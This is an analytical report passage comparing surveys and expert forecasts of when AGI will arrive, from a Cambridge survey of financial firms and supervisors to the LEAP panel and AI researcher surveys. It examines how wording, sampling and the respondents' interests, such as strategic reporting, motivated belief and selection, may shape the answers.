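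The most useful table would show AGI expectations separately for fintechs and traditional institutions. If banks and insurers were also near 50%, the contrast with supervisors would be much more convincing. The next most useful tables would be one comparing firms and supervisors at the same stage of AI adoption, and another comparing them by region. A breakdown by job would be even better, if the Centre recorded respondents' roles in enough detail. Each table should include the organisations that chose neither "achieved" nor "expected by 2030" and show what they answered instead.

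The sample is too small to divide very finely. Splitting the supervisors in half leaves about 59 in each group, with a margin of error of roughly 11 or 12 points on each percentage, and splitting them again would leave very few in each group. A statistical model that considers several characteristics at once would make better use of the answers, but it could include only a few characteristics because only 33 supervisors expect AGI.

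A regional breakdown could also compromise confidentiality. The Centre names the participating authorities, so a table with a row for North America would nearly reveal how two Canadian regulators answered. Merging the smaller regions would avoid this.

AAPOR expects researchers to make anonymised data available on request so that others can check their claims, but lets them withhold it for up to a year after publication. For a report published in April 2026, that year ends in April 2027. On their results web page, Garvey and colleagues offer the report for download, but no dataset.

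## How the figures compare with other surveys and forecasts

Most experts who have given dates for AGI put it decades after 2030, which is roughly the median firm's date in the Cambridge survey. A standing panel of specialists has a median date of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported a median of 2047 from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. About a decade earlier, Müller and Bostrom found a median of around 2040 to 2050, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The Cambridge firms' date does match the median answer of 2030 in an online forecasting survey that anyone could enter, described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

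| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered | What had to happen | Form of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, firms | Oct 2025 to Jan 2026 | About 327 financial firms | AI matches humans on all tasks | Tick "achieved today" or "expected by 2030" | 50% tick |
| Cambridge, supervisors | Oct 2025 to Jan 2026 | About 118 authorities | Same | Same | 28% tick |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Apr to May 2026 | Panel of AI experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | Probability before 2100, then dates | 80%; if it happens, median 2050 |
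| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Oct 2023 | 1,714 AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Probabilities and years | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Oct 2023 | 774 AI researchers | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Probabilities and years | 50% chance by 2116 |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | Volunteers | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | Median date | 2030 |
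| Müller and Bostrom | 2012 to 2013 | AI experts | "High-level machine intelligence" | Year for a given probability | 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 |

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, known as LEAP, has made numerical forecasts about AI in roughly monthly surveys since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, say they sought the kind of expert a policymaker would be inclined to consult. They recruited 339: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Two comparison groups answer the same questions: 60 "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy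 and an individual donor, Craig Falls, supported the work.

LEAP differs from the Cambridge survey in almost every way that matters for a forecast. The institute chose its experts, while the Cambridge firms volunteered. LEAP's members give probabilities, or a low, middle and high estimate, and write out their reasons, whereas the Cambridge respondents ticked a box in the fifth row of a list, in a questionnaire mostly about their own organisations. The median LEAP expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first surveys. The answers to many of LEAP's questions will eventually be known, so the institute can find out who forecasts well.

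In the first three waves, during 2025, Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four kinds of expert. They compared each pair of groups on every question where one answer clearly meant faster progress than another. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20, so some of the 32 may be real differences. But the excess of 12 is hard to interpret, because the same people answered all the questions and the comparisons are therefore not independent.

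This result can't prove that the groups agree. With 76 people in one group and 68 in the other, a gap between two percentages has a margin of error of about 16 points, so LEAP could easily miss a gap of 10 points. It would probably have detected one of 22 points, the gap between Cambridge's firms and supervisors. Working in the industry therefore does not seem to go with forecasts of much faster progress, at least among people who follow AI closely. It is uncertain how far this applies to finance, because LEAP's policy specialists come mainly from think tanks and research institutes, and many of them study AI full time, which few banking supervisors do.

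The panel first gave dates for AGI in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. For this question the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. And running it must cost no more than five times what the equivalent human labour costs. (A footnote to the institute's summary words this differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a harder test.)

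Panellists then estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming that this does happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also put the probability of agreement before 2100 at 80% and, on the same assumption, gave a 50% chance by 2047.

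### What the panel's answers imply for 2030

The 2050 date applies only to futures in which the panel recognises AGI this century. To get the overall probability by a given year, one multiplies the two answers:

P(AGI by year *t*) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(by year *t*, if before 2100)

This gives an overall chance of 20% (0.80 × 0.25) by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s, so "2050" somewhat overstates the panel's confidence.

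The institute did not publish a figure for 2030, so any estimate depends on how the 25% probability before 2039 is spread over the years. If it is spread evenly from 2026, four of the 13 years fall before 2030, which gives about 8%, or 6% after multiplying by 0.80. If the chance starts low and grows, as in a lognormal curve drawn through the 2039 and 2050 dates, the result is about 2%. The panel's answers therefore imply roughly a 2% to 6% chance of AGI by 2030.

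Multiplying medians gives only an approximate result, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts answer as follows.

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2039, if before 2100 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Expert B | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Expert C | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 10% |

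The product of the two medians is 20%, but the median of the experts' individual products is 10%. This error disappears if the experts who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest, because the same person then gives the median answer to both questions. That pattern seems likely, so the approximation is probably reasonable. The institute could avoid the approximation by multiplying each panellist's answers before taking the median.

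Cambridge reported the share of respondents who expect AGI, and LEAP's forecasts can be roughly converted into a comparable share. On the 2025 questions, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the same is true of AGI dates, the experts' middle dates are spread about as widely as the median expert's own estimate. Between 2% and 8% of the panel would then have a middle date of 2030 or earlier and might have counted among those expecting AGI in Cambridge's survey. Cambridge's supervisors, at 28%, are not sceptical compared with this panel.

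### The dispute over the 2030 scenarios

LEAP had asked about 2030 once before, but the institute reported the answers incorrectly. In the first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute then wrote in its white paper that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. Many readers would have taken the 23% as the experts' probability of something close to AGI by 2030, because in the rapid scenario AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures.

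In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard first criticized the survey for offering no scenario with less progress than its "slow" one. In that scenario, AI does about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, and robots unload dishwashers in some homes. Bouchard argued that calling this "slow" could lead people to treat it as the minimum and raise their other estimates.

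The second objection was more damaging. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP's members would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how probable each scenario was. Bouchard compared this to an election forecast, where a predicted 55% of the vote does not mean a 55% chance of winning.

For example, suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% would choose it if it didn't. She should expect an average share of 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26%. If she gives the single most likely share instead, she answers 10%. If she misreads the question as asking for her own probability, she answers 20%. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question.

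One of the white paper's authors, speaking personally, largely defended the question in a reply on the forum. The author argued that panellists only had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered futures with less progress, and that they were sophisticated enough to understand this. More scenarios would have made a long survey longer. The author added that some people had complained that the slow scenario had already come true, and that asking about the future panel let the institute score answers in 2030 and therefore reward accuracy.

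The author did agree that the write-up should say "best matching", and the institute corrected the text after further criticism. By December 2025 the institute was reporting that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". This description is accurate, but it means the 23% is not an estimate of how likely rapid progress is, so it should not be compared with Cambridge's 50%. Bouchard's complaint about the scenarios remains unresolved, since nobody has published answers to a version with a lower starting point.

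The AGI question in the eighth wave also depends on what the panel will say, but it avoids the main problem because respondents estimate the probability of a definite event, a majority of the panel agreeing. It still combines whether AGI arrives with whether experts recognise it. Experts disagree about whether present systems already meet some definitions of AGI, and recognition could easily come a few years late.

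### The survey of AI authors

Before LEAP, the usual source for expert views was the survey that Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023 and published in a journal two years later. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. The answers are more than three years old, so the forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The survey is still the best experiment on the effects of question wording, because the researchers gave different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups.

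One group estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which works out at about 16% by 2030. Another group first considered four jobs, including lorry driver and surgeon, and then estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their forecast reached 50% only in 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the dates are 69 years apart.

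The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, which language models largely drafted and researchers then checked, wrongly describes the occupations question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents were told in both questions to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the 69 years do not indicate how long banks would take to adopt AGI once it existed.

The forecasts also depended on whether respondents were asked for years or probabilities. Half received fixed probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) and supplied the years, and the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. On the tasks question, the forecasts of those who supplied years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, in 2040, while the forecasts of those who supplied probabilities reached it after 34 years, in 2057. Fixed years had also produced later forecasts in the earlier surveys.

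*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts' reanalysis of the same data, recommends pooling the answers to the tasks and occupations questions and showing how widely individual researchers differ. Pooling necessarily gives a date later than 2047, because 2047 is the earlier of the two answers. Quoting 2047 alone as the view of AI researchers leaves out the later answer to nearly the same question.

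AI Impacts sampled more carefully than Cambridge did. Its *FAQ*, by the survey's lead researcher, says the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 15% of those contacted took part. The team also looked up details of people who had not replied and compared them with those who had. It spent much of its outside funding on paying participants, around $50 each, to bring in people with no special interest in the subject. The *FAQ* says the team has little reason to slant results to please funders, because money for such work has been easy to find. This is reasonable, though it is the researchers' own assessment of themselves.

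Opinion in the survey can move abruptly. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for all tasks moved only from 2061 to 2060. Over the next year, which included the launch of ChatGPT, it became 13 years earlier, at 2047. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but in October 2025 still described the results as "coming soon".

### Surveys that ask about something else

Few surveys of executives or officials ask for a date for AGI, which is one reason the Cambridge figures attracted interest. The survey with the most similar respondents is one of 300 bank executives in 31 countries by FT Longitude, a research company. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, sponsored it. According to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), 10% of the executives said in June and July that AI was already making credit or risk decisions on its own, at scale,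 in their bank. Another 25%, or possibly 25% in total, expected this within two years, and 76% expected it within five.

Those are bold expectations for what banks will let AI do, and they are consistent with the Cambridge survey, in which 90% of firms had or expected agentic AI by 2030. But a system can approve loans without being able to do anything else, so these are not forecasts of AGI. They do suggest that many people in banking expect rapid change from AI in general, and someone who expects that may say they expect AGI without having a separate view on whether AI will match human abilities.

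The nearest equivalent on the government side is a survey of 350 foreign policy experts about the year 2035. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026 with money from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, covers who will control advanced AI rather than when it will match people. The experts split almost evenly on whether a few actors (46%) or dozens (54%) would be able to build frontier systems in 2035. Only 5% thought that regulators, courts and other domestic institutions would keep up with the technology. Nearly 70% expected the leading laboratories to be the most powerful non-state actors. The experts clearly expect AI to become very important, but they could have given these answers whether they expected AGI in 2030 or in 2060.

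Two recent surveys of AI researchers are also about attitudes. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London, report the opinions of more than 4,000 researchers, which they believe is the largest such sample. AI Impacts, which runs a competing survey, points out that only 4% of those invited took part. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That is a view about policy, which someone could hold because they think AGI is close or because present systems are already causing harm.

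### Definition, format and sample

Cambridge used one of the most demanding definitions but got one of the earliest dates. Parity on *all* tasks includes plumbing and nursing, which LEAP leaves out by counting only non-physical work. If respondents had applied the definitions strictly, the Cambridge firms should have given a later date than LEAP's experts, but their date was 20 years earlier. LEAP's conditions on cost and on agreement among the panel push its date back, but hardly by enough to explain this. Many Cambridge respondents probably had something looser in mind, as the 39 who thought AGI already existed must have. The change from "tasks" to "occupations" shows that even a small difference in what people picture can move the date by decades, so a loose definition alone could explain the whole gap between 50% and the few per cent that LEAP implies.

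The format is less likely to have raised the Cambridge figures, at least through the effect that Grace and colleagues measured. They found that researchers gave later forecasts when the question supplied the year, as Cambridge's did. If finance professionals react in the same way, more than half of the firms would have given a date of 2030 or earlier if the Centre had asked them for one. Other features of the format may have raised the figures. AGI came fifth in a list that began with ordinary data analytics, and someone who has just marked four technologies as achieved or expected may go on to mark a fifth. Bouchard had a similar worry about LEAP's scenarios. The Centre could have tested for this by giving half of the respondents the list in reverse order.

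Comparing LEAP with the AI Futures Project's forecasters is the most useful way to see the effect of the sample. Their definitions are similar, since both concern mental rather than physical work, and "every cognitive task" is if anything the harder of the two. The median date was 2030 among the AI Futures Project's volunteers and 2050 among LEAP's chosen experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the volunteers as "junior AI professionals" of a kind common among people who work on AI safety, though it acknowledges that this is an oversimplification. The choice of respondents can therefore change the median by about 20 years, which is as large as the gap between LEAP and the Cambridge firms.

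How respondents were selected seems to matter more than their profession. LEAP's economists, computer scientists and superforecasters give similar forecasts, even though the superforecasters are not AI specialists. The big differences appear when respondents select themselves out of interest in the subject. The Cambridge firms also selected themselves, and they were unusually engaged with AI.

Region may contribute too. In all three of their surveys, Grace and colleagues found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. If the same difference exists in finance, Asia-Pacific's larger share among Cambridge's firms than among supervisors explains part of the gap between the two groups, and the scarcity of North Americans among supervisors seems less important in explaining their caution.

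The spread can't be divided precisely among the three causes, because no two surveys differ in only one of them. Of the three, a loose definition and self-selection seem the most likely to have raised the Cambridge totals. But neither explains as easily why the supervisors' total was 22 points lower than the firms', since supervisors answered the same question and also volunteered.

### What has changed since the fieldwork

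All of these answers predate the most recent advances. In October 2025, as the Cambridge survey opened, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. That is well short of LEAP's definition, which requires 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation. Still, managers who answered in 2025 were judging a technology that was much less capable of such projects than it is now.

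The experts with later dates have also underestimated progress on at least one measure. In an earlier wave of LEAP, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from newer results that this forecast was substantially too low.

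By contrast, Epoch AI found that the volunteers with a median date of 2030 were about right on most of the AI research benchmarks they forecast for 2025. The AI Futures Project adds that the volunteers underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue. Forecasting a test score a year ahead is much easier than forecasting AGI, so a group that does the first well may still do the second badly. But these results are a reason not to assume that LEAP's 2050 is correct and the Cambridge firms are wrong.

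LEAP's members have changed their minds only a little. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters shifted about five times as far as the public in response to the same news. A new Cambridge survey would probably find higher totals, but the gap between firms and supervisors might widen or narrow, depending on how closely each group has followed events.

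Other forecasts have moved closer to 2030 or to earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that prediction markets and models based on growth in computing power pointed to the 2030s, and that forecasts for some definitions of AGI had fallen from 50 years away to about five. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. According to Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), the AI Futures Project predicted in November that an AI would be able to match the staff of an AI laboratory in 2027. An AI that can do AI research may not be able to do every other job, so this is not a date for AGI as Cambridge defined it. The signatories and forecasters also come from the part of the field where expectations are highest,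 though they have a closer view of the newest systems than most respondents to any of these surveys.

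## How interests could shape what each group says

The organisations' interests may explain the 22-point gap between firms and supervisors. A vendor, for example, may profit when customers expect AGI soon, and this could affect how its employees answer a survey in several ways. Respondents may say something they do not believe because it is in their interest (*strategic reporting*). They may sincerely believe what suits them (*motivated belief*). Or people who already expected AGI soon may have been more likely to work for vendors or answer the survey (a *selection effect*).

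### Exaggerating on purpose

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has an *x* per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and reports a figure *r*. Each point added to the report brings a benefit *b*, such as more interest from customers. The cost of misreporting grows with the square of the distance from the truth, because people rarely notice small exaggerations and often notice large ones. The forecaster then chooses *r* to maximise

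*b* × *r* − (*r* − *x*)²

Raising the report by one more small step brings *b* and costs 2(*r* − *x*), so the best report is the one at which these are equal:

*r* = *x* + *b*/2

A forecaster who believes the probability is 40% and has a *b* of 10 reports 45%. The five extra points bring a benefit of 50 and a penalty of 25, for a net gain of 25. Reporting 50% would bring a benefit of 100 and a penalty of 100, for a net gain of zero. If *b* is zero, the forecaster reports honestly. If *b* is negative, as it might be for an official who would suffer for raising an alarm, the forecaster reports a lower probability than they believe.

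The Cambridge respondents could only tick the box or leave it empty, so they could not report 45%. If a tick counts as a report of 100% and an empty box as 0%, the same formula makes ticking worthwhile whenever *x* is above 50 − *b*/2. With a *b* of 10, the cut-off falls from 50% to 45%. Only respondents whose belief lies between those figures change their answer, so the effect on the total depends on how many of them there are. With the two bell curves used earlier for supervisors, the lower cut-off would raise their 28% to 37% if opinions were widely spread and to 47% if they were close together.

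*b* can be above zero only if some audience rewards the answer. Because the Cambridge survey was confidential, a vendor could gain only from a higher published figure for vendors as a group. One vendor's answer moved that figure by less than a percentage point, and every competitor would have shared the benefit. Deliberate exaggeration therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the answers.

### Forecasters with a reputation to protect

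Most research on strategic reporting concerns economists who predict growth and inflation for a living. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) explains how forecasters with identical opinions can publish different forecasts. In its model, some customers follow forecasters closely, while occasional customers go to whoever did best last time. Suppose ten forecasters agree that growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 30% chance of being 3% and a 20% chance of being 1%. If all ten predict 2%, they have a 50% chance of being right and must share the publicity, so each can expect 5% of it. A forecaster who switches to 3% has a 30% chance of getting all the publicity. No one gains by switching once five predict 2%, three predict 3% and two predict 1%.

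In the working-paper version, Bennett, Geoum and Laster (1997) compared this model with twenty years of forecasts from the Blue Chip Economic Indicators survey. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly made predictions far from it. The size of the gap depended on the forecaster's industry, which fits the idea that some employers value publicity more than others.

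Concern for reputation can also make forecasters more timid. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen contrast the contest for publicity with a market where people try to work out how well informed each forecaster is. In such a market, a forecaster whose own analysis turns out far from the truth looks ill informed, so staying near what everybody already expects is safer.

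Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combined both motives in one model and estimated it from 1,318 growth forecasts published in *Business Week* for the years 1972 to 2004. In their model, honest forecasters would give 13% of the weight to their own analysis and the rest to the public expectation, but the real forecasters gave their own analysis 27%. If everyone expected growth of 2% and one forecaster's analysis pointed to 6%, the honest forecast would be about 2.5% and the published one about 3.1%. The researchers attribute this difference to competition for attention, but acknowledge that overconfidence would produce the same pattern.

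In the model, neither motive makes forecasts too high or too low on average. Marinovic and colleagues get such a bias only when they add a reward for optimism. So if strategy explains why vendors' total is higher than supervisors', vendors must gain from predicting an early date in particular, not just from looking clever. The exception is when the groups differ in what sounds sensible to them. A 2030 date for AGI is ordinary at a technology conference but may sound eccentric in a central bank, so respondents in both places could be giving the answer their peers would find sensible.

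Anonymity does not always remove these effects. In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 economists give anonymous forecasts each quarter. The forecasts reacted too little to news that everyone had and too much to each forecaster's own information, as you would expect if the forecasters were trying to stand out. Apparently, the economists find it convenient to send the survey the same numbers they publish elsewhere under their own names. The Federal Reserve's staff forecasts, which remain internal for five years, showed no such pattern. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the economists' true beliefs differ from one another by 20% to 80% less than their survey answers do.

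Whether this applies to the Cambridge survey depends on how many respondents had a public position on AGI to repeat. A technology manager at a bank probably had none, but a start-up founder who regularly tells investors that AGI will arrive by 2030 may well have given the same answer in the survey without trying to influence the result.

### Analysts whose employers gain from optimism

Stock analysts resemble AI vendors more closely than economists do, because analysts' employers often profit from optimism. Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, compared "buy" recommendations for companies that had recently gone public. Some came from analysts at the investment bank that had handled the share sale, and others from unconnected brokers. Before, at the time of and after the recommendation, the shares that the bank's analysts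 recommended did worse than those the other brokers recommended.

The Independent put the difference at more than 55% after two years. It also quoted Michaely as saying that 12 of 14 major brokers had a better record when they recommended companies that were not their clients. Because this compares each broker with itself, the difference is unlikely to come from the banks employing weaker analysts.

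Individual analysts can also benefit from optimism. Marinovic and colleagues cite research by Hong and Kubik, who found that more optimistic analysts had more successful careers even when their accuracy was the same. They also cite a study of brokerage mergers, which found greater bias where fewer analysts competed.

None of this shows whether the analysts believed their recommendations, since someone who has worked with a client for months may honestly overrate it. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, looked for evidence that analysts tell different people different things. They found cases in which an analyst publicly recommended a share while fund managers connected to that analyst were selling it. These managers were more likely to vote for the analyst in "star analyst" competitions, apparently as thanks for private advice. The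 recommended shares that the voting managers bought did better than the ones they sold.

The researchers could not listen to the conversations, so they inferred the advice from trades and votes. Still, sincere optimism explains this pattern poorly, because a sincere analyst would have given everyone the same advice. If AI vendors behave similarly, they exaggerate in their sales material and are more candid in private, so they should give later dates for AGI in a confidential questionnaire than in their marketing.

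### Sincere beliefs that happen to pay

Motivated belief can occur without an audience because respondents mislead themselves. In *Mindful Economics* (2016), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole treat beliefs as something that people partly choose. A belief may be pleasant to hold, or useful because confidence helps someone work hard and persuade others. People protect such beliefs by avoiding unwelcome information or explaining it away, and they make worse decisions as a result. The reporting formula also applies here if *x* is the probability that the evidence supports and *r* is the probability that the person comes to believe. When mistakes have only minor consequences for the person, *r* can be far from *x*.

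Interests could easily shape what people say about the date of AGI. Nobody will know for years whose forecast was right, and a manager at a 20-person software company makes few decisions that depend on whether machines match humans in 2030 or 2045.

Political bias in economic forecasts gives a rough idea of how large such an effect might be. Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert linked economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s forecasting survey to their political affiliations. According to their abstract, as reposted in Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Republicans forecast growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher when a Republican was president. In the *Business Week* data, the standard deviation of forecasts made in the same year averaged 0.84 points, so the partisan effect is about 36% to 48% of the usual spread. If opinions about AGI follow a bell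 curve, a shift of that relative size would raise the share who expect it from 28% to between 41% and 46%.

This comparison is loose because the surveys differ, party loyalty is not a commercial interest, and some economists may have been pleasing political allies instead of saying what they believed. But it suggests that a bias of ordinary size could produce more than half of the gap between supervisors and firms.

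The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey contains a possible case of motivated belief. In it, 10% of firms expected AI to bring a net increase in jobs overall, but 36% expected one in their own organisation. Respondents had nobody to impress with these answers. Both expectations could be right if the sample contains many young companies that are taking business from larger ones, which is plausible given how many small fintechs took part. But people tend to be optimistic about their own employer's prospects, which probably explains some of the difference.

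However, interests leave a lot of disagreement unexplained. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. These people have much the same financial interest, so something else must explain their disagreement.

### Beliefs that came before the job

Selection could make the groups' answers differ even if nobody lies or deceives themselves. People only need to have held different opinions about AGI before they chose their work, and to have let those opinions affect the choice. Suppose that 30% of the people who could work for an AI vendor expect AGI by 2030, and that they are 2.5 times as likely as the others to take such a job. Vendors would then employ 75 people who expect it for every 70 who do not, so 52% of their staff would expect AGI by 2030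 although nobody had changed their mind. Financial supervision may attract people of the opposite temperament, who enjoy distrusting large promises, because the job requires it.

Here the interest results from the belief. A founder who expects AGI puts her savings into an AI company, which then also gives her a financial reason to expect it. An outsider who meets her a year later will find it very hard to tell whether the belief or the interest came first. Choosing whether to answer a questionnaire about AI can have the same kind of effect, as the earlier calculation for firms that did not reply showed.

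How much to trust vendors' answers depends on why these people chose the industry, which the survey percentage doesn't show. Those who studied the technology and found it convincing may be better informed than supervisors, but the answers of those who are simply easy to excite deserve less trust.

### What vendors, firms and supervisors stand to gain or lose

An AI vendor gains when its customers feel they must act soon. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance makes the case for urgency too in its closing chapter, warning that firms slow to build generative and agentic AI may be left at a lasting disadvantage. Urgency is especially useful to vendors because the benefits of today's products are hard to prove. Of the firms surveyed, 55% found it difficult to measure the value of AI, rising to 76% among large financial institutions. Buyers who can't calculate the return on a product may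 still be willing to pay for what it could lead to.

Advertising AGI is nevertheless awkward for a small vendor. A bank that expects a machine able to do everything by 2030 has a good reason to put off buying a tool that only checks identity papers. Once the machine exists, the laboratory that built it might sell it to the bank directly. A quarter of the vendors thought that by 2030 the winner would take the whole market, and most of them are too small to be the likely winner. Talk of human-level machines could also lead to stricter rules. A vendor benefits most when customers expect rapid improvement in the kind of product it already sells, which for most vendors isn't AGI.

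Financial firms fear falling behind their competitors, and their managers have to defend what they have already spent on AI. If AGI is only a few years away, managers can present disappointing results as the early stage of something much bigger. But 53% of firms in the Cambridge survey spend less than $100,000 a year on AI, and few managers would need to invoke AGI to justify that. Firms also have reasons to hope that AGI comes late. It could allow newcomers to copy expertise that took a bank decades to build. Respondents may also worry about their own jobs, since 24% of the firms already expect AI to cause a net loss of jobs by 2030.

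The main risk for supervisors is blame. Politicians and the press criticise them for missing dangers, but a false alarm also does harm, since it can unsettle markets and make people ignore the next warning. Which risk matters more depends on whether the danger is their responsibility, and few if any supervisors have a mandate to watch for AGI. Failing to foresee it would therefore hurt them less than failing to foresee a bank run, while sounding excited about it might lose them some respect now.

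Budgets could affect supervisors' answers in either direction. Nearly half of the authorities said that a lack of AI training (48%) or of skilled staff (47%) held back their use of AI, and overstretched authorities have little reason to look for new risks. On the other hand, predicting AGI by 2030 would give them a strong argument for more funding. Most supervisors (78%) expect AI to make a significant or transformative contribution to their objectives by 2030, so they do not play down AI in general.

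On balance, firms and vendors seem to have somewhat more to gain from an early date than supervisors do. But each group also has reasons to prefer a later date, so no one could have predicted a gap of 22 points from their interests alone.

### The leading laboratories

The companies trying to build AGI have far more at stake than the vendors in the Cambridge sample. Their leaders also make public forecasts under their own names, which gives them an audience for strategic reporting. Investors are an important part of that audience, because their belief that AGI is near can raise a company's share price. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, *Fortune* reported that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. Its seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their personal motive, but the company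 still needs investors' money.

Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms investing most in AI often make the boldest claims about when AGI will arrive. Their investment is therefore not independent evidence for their forecasts. A company may also spend heavily because it fears that a rival will get there first, whatever date it expects. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. According to Sarma and colleagues, such forecasts help to attract funding and staff. But they also imply that governments urgently need to regulate AI, and a company that only wanted to sell shares might prefer to avoid implying that.

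In 2026 some of the same leaders called for slower development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did so in September and outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require frontier laboratories to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training, and a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the September call, while David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture".

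Regulatory capture means that an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. The usual argument is that strict rules protect companies that are already rich, because a risk assessment or a team of evaluators costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one. Slower AI development would also give the leading companies more time to earn money from their existing models. A group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

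Amodei's plan only partly fits this charge. The rules are meant for frontier laboratories, so a start-up far behind them might avoid most of the burden until it began to catch up. The waiting period would delay whoever is ahead, and the government could use its power to block training against Anthropic. It is also odd for a company that has just filed to sell shares to tell investors that the government should be able to stop its main activity. Still, a company gives up much less when its rivals have to slow down too, and the plan stops short of the general pause that would hurt the laboratories most. The critics have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in younger AI companies stand to lose from rules that favour established ones.

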